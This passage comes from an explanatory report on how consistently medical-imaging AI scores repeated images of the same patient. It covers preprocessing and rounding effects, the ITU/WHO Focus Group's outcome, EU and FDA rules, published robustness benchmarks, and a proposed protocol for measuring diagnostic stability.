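With the second window, the two brighter values are both pure white, and the network cannot recover the difference between them.

The software then shrinks the image to the size the network expects. OpenCV, a widely used image library, by default calculates each new pixel from only the four nearest original pixels, two along each axis. If it shrinks a row to a quarter of its length, the values 200, 0, 0, 0 become 0, because it uses only the middle two. Averaging all four would give 50. Shrinking an X-ray from 3,000 to 224 pixels on each side this way uses about 2% of the original pixels. Pillow, another common library, calculates each new pixel from a wider area, so it uses every original pixel. A small bright spot can therefore disappear with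 OpenCV but remain visible with Pillow. Subsampling inside a network causes the same problem, but here it happens before the network receives the image.

Two computers can calculate slightly different scores from identical pixels. Some systems store numbers with fewer digits to save time. If a system stores the final logit in 256 steps between −8 and 8, rounding changes it by up to 0.03, which can move a score near 0.50 by almost 0.01. Rounding in earlier layers can add to this.

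The order of additions also matters. In the common 16-bit format, numbers just above 2,048 come in steps of two, so 2,048 + 1 is rounded back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But if the computer adds 1 + 1 first and then adds 2,048, it gets 2,050. Graphics processors and software libraries differ in the order they use. The resulting shifts are usually tiny and matter mainly for patients very close to the threshold.

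Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied such mismatches in *SysNoise*. They tested more than 20 models on image and language tasks, changing details of the system between training and use. Small differences added up to a noticeable effect, and training on altered images gave only limited protection. Their images were not medical, so the size of the effect may not carry over to diagnosis.

The radiology document includes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Brasília compressed the test images of COVID-Next, a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They used JPEG, which makes files smaller by discarding detail and can leave visible blocks in the picture. The network's accuracy on uncompressed images was 94.76%. Moderate compression made almost no difference, but accuracy fell markedly once the compression ratio dropped below 0.10. The researchers also tested images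 shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels before compression. The text and the figure caption are inconsistent about which curves show these images, so the effect of shrinking is unclear.

A network that classifies brain tumours also kept its accuracy under some combinations of shrinking and compression. The ITU warns that these results cannot be extended to other cases.

The researchers wrote software that repeats the test at many compression settings and saves a table of correct and incorrect answers for each one. The tables contain only totals, although comparing the answers for each image would require no additional images.

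A hidden benchmark normally processes every file in the same way. If the organisers supply converted images, the test leaves out the conversion that a hospital would have to do. If the developer uploads a complete package, the test includes the package's conversion step, but hospitals may still use different hardware or send compressed files. Testing inside several hospitals would include more of this variation. But each hospital also has different patients, so the organisers could not tell whether the software or the patients caused a difference in results. To find out, they would have to process the same files in more than one way.

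### What the group left behind

The Focus Group closed on 30 September 2023 with 36 completed documents. ITU approved 14 of the 24 topic descriptions for publication, including radiology, eye disease and tuberculosis. It did not approve those for dermatology, histopathology or snakebite, although all three were among the first eight topics.

The benchmarking platform did not become the international service that the early plans described. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the group's final report, calls the group's software a proof of concept and the work "far from complete". The group passed its documents to an ITU committee that develops technical standards.

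ITU and WHO launched the successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, with the World Intellectual Property Organization in July 2023. The initiative took over the software project under the name Open Code Infrastructure.

### What regulators require

The group's documents are informative, so no company has to follow them. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires developers to design software "to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". It does not set the number of repeated images a company must test or the amount a score may change.

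Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. These systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and their instructions must state their accuracy. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a system's outputs may shift.

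This duty does not apply to medical devices yet. The original date for AI in regulated products was August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved it to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The amendment also set a date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems outside product law, such as those used in hiring.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that addresses repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement across different conditions, such as another scanner or operator. FDA guidance is not binding, so a company can use another method to show that its device complies with the law.

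The rules on planned changes have a firmer legal basis. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorize a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends what to include in a plan for AI software. The 2023 ITU document on clinical evaluation describes an earlier version of this idea, so its account of US rules is out of date.

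The protection such a plan offers depends on its tests. If the only condition is that the AUROC must not fall, a company could release an update that misses different patients than the old version did. The plan also covers only the changes a company makes to its own device. When another manufacturer's update to the mammography machine changes the scores of an unchanged AI, someone still has to notice.

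## How a benchmark can measure unstable scores

The ITU's platform did not compare a network's predictions for different images of one patient, but several research groups have built test sets for similar comparisons, usually by altering one image by computer. These test sets are modeled on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, two collections of altered everyday photographs from 2019. ImageNet-C measures how well networks classify degraded photographs, while ImageNet-P measures how often a prediction changes over a series of small perturbations. Only ImageNet-P measures instability directly, but most of the medical test sets follow ImageNet-C.

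### Test sets made by altering images

*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) presents two test sets made from 319 dermoscopic images of 194 melanomas and 125 nevi, all confirmed by biopsy. One set contains low-quality versions of the images, and the other contains versions with small changes. Developers can download the images but not the diagnoses, and they send their network's answers to the researchers for scoring. All four CNNs the researchers tested had trouble with both sets. Withholding the diagnoses protects only the accuracy test, because developers can measure stability by counting class flips without knowing which lesions are malignant.

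*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Robust-Benchmark, a collection of image sequences made from skin, retinal and chest images. Each sequence begins with the original image, and each later frame differs slightly from the one before. The sequences cover 14 types of perturbation, including blur, rotation, tilt and snow, though snow is less plausible in medical images. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs that receive different predictions. Noise does not build up from frame to frame, so for noise the researchers compare every frame with the original.

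These two ways of counting can give very different results. If a network calls the first three frames of a six-frame sequence negative and the last three positive, one of the five neighbouring pairs differs (20%), but three of the five later frames differ from the original (60%). If its answers alternate, all five neighbouring pairs differ (100%), but still only three of the five later frames differ from the original (60%).

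The flip probability was 9.5% for a melanoma network, 12.4% for a retinal network and 38.1% for CheXNet, the chest X-ray network that Zech and colleagues retrained 50 times. CheXNet makes 14 yes-or-no predictions for each image, so if a change in any of them counts as a flip, it has many more chances to flip than a network with one prediction. Xu and colleagues link the 38.1% to the sequences that change the image's scale, so this figure may not be an average over all 14 perturbations.

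They conclude from further tests on melanoma images that larger and more accurate networks are less stable. This holds within the ResNet family, where the flip probability rose from about 1.1% for ResNet50 to 4.7% for ResNet152 and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. But Inception-v3 was the least accurate of the six networks they compared, at 82.3%, and had the second-highest flip probability, about 6.6%.

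In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose perturbations to suit each of 12 datasets, such as air bubbles on tissue slides and black corners on dermoscopic images. They applied each perturbation at five levels of severity and measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. Because some perturbations are harder than others, they divided each network's drop in balanced accuracy by AlexNet's drop under the same perturbation, then averaged these ratios.

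| Network | Original images | Altered images | Loss in percentage points | Average loss relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 166% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 148% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 114% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 60% |

DenseNet121 lost more percentage points than ResNet50 but has the better relative result. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its relative loss is higher. This can happen because the relative loss averages the ratios of a network's losses to AlexNet's, and a perturbation that hardly affects AlexNet can produce a large ratio. If AlexNet loses 2 points under one perturbation and 20 under another, and a second network loses 4 and 16, the second network has the smaller average loss (10 points compared with 11), but its ratios are 2.0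 and 0.8, which average 1.4. A benchmark that reports such ratios should therefore also publish the original losses.

Developers can also train on the perturbations in a published benchmark. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the perturbations used in the test, its average AUROC on the altered images rose by 0.092. The gain was 0.040 on categories of perturbation excluded from training, about the same as the 0.039 from a general-purpose augmentation method.

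### Probabilistic robustness

A tester can also draw perturbations at random and estimate how often the network is right. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define the probabilistic robustness of an image as

R = P(f(x′) = y)

Here x′ is a randomly altered copy of the image, f(x′) is the class the network predicts for it, and y is the correct class. Unlike adversarial robustness, this value depends on how likely each perturbation is, so the tester has to state both the permitted perturbations and their distribution.

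Zhang and colleagues tested two CNNs on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the unaltered images and more robust under defocus (72.3%), but about as robust as ResNet-18 under changes in saturation (76.9%) and motion blur (40.7%).

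The paper also describes probabilistic robustness as the chance that a prediction remains unchanged, which doesn't match its formula. An image that the network always misclassifies in the same way has a value of 0 under the formula but 1 under the description.

Averaged over all the images, the formula gives the network's expected accuracy on altered images, so models A and B from the first section would both get 80%, although only A changes its answers. Under the other definition, A would get 68% and B 100%. A benchmark that uses the formula can still distinguish the models if it publishes the value for each image, since A would have 0.8 for every lesion and B would have either 0 or 1.

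### Tests of medical foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train on very big datasets and then adapt to many tasks. Most are transformers, so results from them do not apply directly to CNNs, but testers can use the same methods for both.

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 40 types of perturbation to eight kinds of medical image. They set the strength of each perturbation using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The altered image had an SSIM with the original of 0.90 to 0.98 at the mildest of five levels and 0.50 to 0.59 at the strongest. Blur and noise at the same level are therefore roughly comparable in how much they change the image visually, but their effects on diagnosis can differ. For example, blurring away one tiny calcification hardly changes the SSIM of a whole mammogram.

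The perturbations reversed the ranking of two general-purpose models that answered questions about the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points on the perturbed ones. GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.0% to about 44%. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these figures are weak evidence about their current products.

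Other suites measure the loss of performance. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C, which has seven perturbations at five levels. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) introduces RobustMed-Bench, which adds noise to both images and questions, and reports that leading models did worse with either kind of noise.

Real repeats are easier to collect in pathology because a laboratory can scan a glass slide again without involving the patient. *SCORPION* (2025) presents a public collection of tissue scanned on five machines, with 480 samples according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Earlier collections contained paired scans, but researchers mostly used them to test accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner rather than to check whether a network gave the same result for both scans of the same tissue.

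Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, compared results for the same tissue by scanning 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines and using five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene. On 224 held-out specimens, the AUROC was between 0.733 and 0.821. The average coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of a specimen's six outputs was between 0.324 and 0.450. A training method that rewards similar features for scans of the same specimen lowered this coefficient by 8% to 69%, depending on the model, and slightly raised every AUROC.

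Carloni and colleagues calculated this coefficient from the logits, so borderline specimens can dominate it. Logits of 0.1 and 0.3 have a coefficient of 0.5, and logits of 3 and 5 have one of 0.25, although the difference within each pair is about the same when the logits are converted to scores (0.05 and 0.04). For logits of −0.1 and 0.1, the mean is zero and the coefficient is undefined. An advantage of using logits is that temperature scaling cannot change the coefficient, since dividing every logit by the same constant changes the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor. Zech and colleagues calculated their coefficient of 0.543 from scores, so it is not comparable with coefficients calculated from logits.

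PathoROB, a benchmark introduced in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found weaknesses in all 20 models it covered. One of its measures, the robustness index, looks at which images have similar features inside the model. It counts neighbouring pairs with the same tissue class but different hospitals (SO) and pairs with different classes but the same hospital (OS):

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

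With 60 pairs of the first kind and 40 of the second, the index is 0.6. A low value is a useful warning that images resemble each other because of where they were made, but it does not show how many diagnoses would change. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a training method that raised the index for all seven models tested, in one case from 0.470 to 0.836. The balanced accuracy of a simple classifier using the same features changed by at most half a percentage point, and calibration worsened for several models.

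*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examined how scanners affect 14 models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that, in a controlled comparison of identical slides, the AUROC remained largely stable while calibration shifted from scanner to scanner. A benchmark that measured calibration only on the pooled images could miss this shift, because overestimated risks on one scanner can cancel underestimated risks on another.

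### One network, seven figures

The published measures would give different numbers even if everyone used the same images. For example, a benchmark might have 100 patients with five images each and a decision threshold of 0.5. Ninety patients get the same score on all five images, and 80 of them are diagnosed correctly. The other ten are all ill and score 0.45 on three images and 0.55 on two.

Each patient's five images form ten pairs. For each of the ten unstable patients, six of these pairs have one score above the threshold and one below it, which makes 60 of the 1,000 pairs.

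| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of images with different diagnoses | 6% |
| Patients with at least one differing diagnosis | 10% |
| Mean absolute change in score between two images | 0.006 |
| 95% limits of agreement, from the standard deviation | ±0.05 |
| 95% limits of agreement, from the percentiles | ±0.10 |
| Probabilistic robustness, correct answers | 84% |
| Probabilistic robustness, unchanged answers | 94% |

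The two limits of agreement differ because the first calculation assumes the differences are normally distributed, but 94% of them are exactly zero and the rest are 0.10 in either direction.

The measures also respond differently to changes in the test. With only two images per patient, the share of patients with a differing diagnosis would fall from 10% to about 6%, while the share of differing pairs would stay the same on average. The share of patients therefore means little without the number of images per patient. The same applies to the number of altered copies that Young and colleagues made of each lesion. If the threshold were 0.6 and the other 90 diagnoses did not change, there would be no class flips, but the mean change in score and the limits of agreement would stay the same.

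Accuracy before and after a perturbation sets only loose limits on the number of flips. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework for robust, calibrated, and statistically validated* describes a network that classified 98.39% of retinal scans correctly and whose accuracy changed by at most 0.36 percentage points under noise, blur and changes in brightness. If accuracy fell by that much, the share of scans that switched between right and wrong was at least 0.36%, if every switch was a new error, and at most 3.6%, if the network corrected all its earlier errors and made new ones on other scans. For a network with an accuracy of 80% before and after, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

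### How the choice of image affects a ranking

Unstable scores also make a benchmark's ranking less reliable. Suppose a benchmark contains 400 cases with one image each. For 320 of them, a network gives the same diagnosis whichever image the organisers choose. For each of the other 80, it gives the correct diagnosis on half of the possible images. Its number of correct diagnoses among these 80 varies like the number of heads in 80 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.5. Over 400 cases, this is 1.1 percentage points of accuracy.

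If a second network is equally accurate and equally unstable, and the two networks' errors are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.1, or 1.6 points. Nearly a quarter of the time, one network would score at least two points higher than the other only because of the images chosen. The gap would vary less if both networks erred on the same poor images, since their errors would partly cancel out.

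The organisers can reduce this variation by collecting five independent images per case, scoring each separately and averaging the accuracy. The standard deviation of a network's accuracy then falls to 1.1/√5, or 0.5 points, and the standard deviation of the gap between two networks falls to 0.7 points. Two equally good networks would then differ by two points or more only about once in 200 comparisons.

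These figures describe a fixed set of cases, and choosing other patients would add variation. If the network is right on 280 of the 320 stable cases, its accuracy is 80%, and the standard deviation over both patients and images is 2.0 points with one image per case. Five images per case would reduce it to 1.7 points, while 2,000 different patients with one image each would reduce it to 0.9. To measure accuracy precisely, organisers should therefore add more patients before adding more images of the same ones, though they still need some repeat images to measure stability.

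### A protocol

The organisers first fix every preprocessing step, including the version of the image library, the resizing method and the contrast window, and publish the code. If a product has its own preprocessing, they test the complete package and record its version. They also run some files through each system twice. Any difference between a file's two scores comes from the software or hardware, so they can separate it from differences between images.

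Next, the organisers collect real repeat images. Ordinary clinic staff take at least two images of each patient during one visit and reposition the camera or the patient between them. They keep every image except those the clinic would normally reject as unusable, because selecting the better ones would make the network look more stable. They also take an image with another device to measure reproducibility, which the organisers report separately.

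A few hundred patients are enough for a useful estimate of how often a model's results for two images of the same patient disagree. If they disagree for 10% of 400 patients, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 13%. With 100 patients and the same rate, it is about 4% to 16%.

The developer sets the decision threshold before the test, using data from patients outside the test set. Choosing it on the test images would inflate the measured accuracy and could also hide class flips, because the threshold might fall in a range with few scores. Where hospitals normally set their own thresholds, as in mammography, the organisers give the developer a separate sample from each site to adjust the threshold, and they treat this adjustment as part of the system under test.

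For each site, they then report discrimination (AUROC, diagnostic sensitivity and specificity), calibration, and stability. The stability results should include the share of image pairs that receive different diagnoses, the mean change in score, the limits of agreement, and the number of images per patient.

Pooling results across hospitals can hide a serious problem at one of them. If 2% of 900 patients at one hospital and 20% of 100 patients at another get two different diagnoses, the pooled rate is only 3.8%. Results from hospitals that supplied training data should also be reported separately from the others. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) finds that pathology foundation models become less accurate and more variable when test images are unlike the training images.

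Finally, the organisers calculate confidence intervals by resampling. If there are 400 patients, software draws 400 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It resamples each drawn patient's images in the same way, then recalculates the accuracy. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two networks, it uses the same resampled patients and images for both and calculates the difference in accuracy each time.

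Patients have to come first because images of the same patient resemble one another. In the ranking example, treating five images of each of 400 patients as 2,000 independent cases would give a standard deviation of 0.9 points instead of the correct 1.7. The error can be much larger in pathology. Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits*, point out that a single slide image can contain billions of pixels, while a dataset usually has relatively few independent cases. Researchers divide each slide into many small tiles, but this does not increase the number of patients.

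Resampling both patients and images makes the interval slightly too wide, because it counts part of the variation between a patient's images twice. In the example, it gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It also understates the disagreement rate, because the software may draw the same image twice, and an image always agrees with itself. With two images per patient, this happens half the time and halves the measured disagreement. For measures that compare images, the software should resample only the patients and keep each patient's images together.

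Repeating the training does not replace this procedure. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports the spread of its results over three training runs and notes that this spread does not describe uncertainty about patients.

### Objections

Collecting repeat images takes staff time, and repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, but organisers need repeats for only some of the cases in the benchmark. They can measure stability without a confirmed diagnosis, which saves much of the cost where confirmation requires a biopsy or years of follow-up. Laboratories can rescan slides, and hospitals already have pairs of X-rays that doctors ordered for other reasons, like those Kim and colleagues used. These pairs are not a random sample of patients, so organisers should describe how they found them.

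Artificial perturbations are easier to produce but may be unrealistic. In Maron and colleagues' earlier study, remedies that worked on altered images helped much less with real repeated photographs. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* indicates that simple corrections for scanner differences remove only part of the effect, even though changing the scanner seems to move all the images by nearly the same amount in a model's feature space.

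Artificial perturbations are still useful for finding causes, because a tester can change only the focus and count the flips. A benchmark could include both kinds of test and report them separately. If several networks rank in the same order on both, the artificial test is probably a reasonable substitute for the real one on that task. The organisers should keep some perturbations secret, since results from MedMNIST-C suggest that training on published perturbations improves test results more than it improves performance on unfamiliar changes.

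A benchmark can't rely on stability alone, because a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. After Xu and colleagues retrained their melanoma and retinal networks on adversarial examples, the flip probability fell to 0.0% for both, but the retinal network classified only 31.1% of adversarial images correctly. Measures of relative performance have a similar weakness. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) found that some models that match X-rays with written reports kept a larger share of their original performance on blurred images, but warns that this is "not a sign of robustness".

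One remedy is to report the percentage of ill patients whom the network calls positive on every image and, separately, the percentage of healthy patients whom it calls negative on every image. A network that always answers "negative" gets 0% for the ill patients and 100% for the healthy ones. Combining the figures would obscure the failure on ill patients, because the network would score 90% in a population where 10% are ill.

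If a benchmark has several images per patient and the organisers average the scores before making one diagnosis, they might be testing a procedure that no clinic uses. Evaluating each image separately avoids this problem. When a product's instructions require three images, however, the average of three is the correct thing to test, and measuring its stability takes two sets of three images per patient.

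Combining images changes accuracy as well as stability. Suppose a clinic takes a majority vote over five independent images of a case. If the network gets 60% of the case's images right, the vote is right 68% of the time. If it gets 40% right, the vote is right only 32% of the time, and if it gets half right, the vote is right 50% of the time. A vote over five images would therefore leave the standard deviation in the ranking example at 1.1 points, while scoring the same five images separately reduces it to 0.5.
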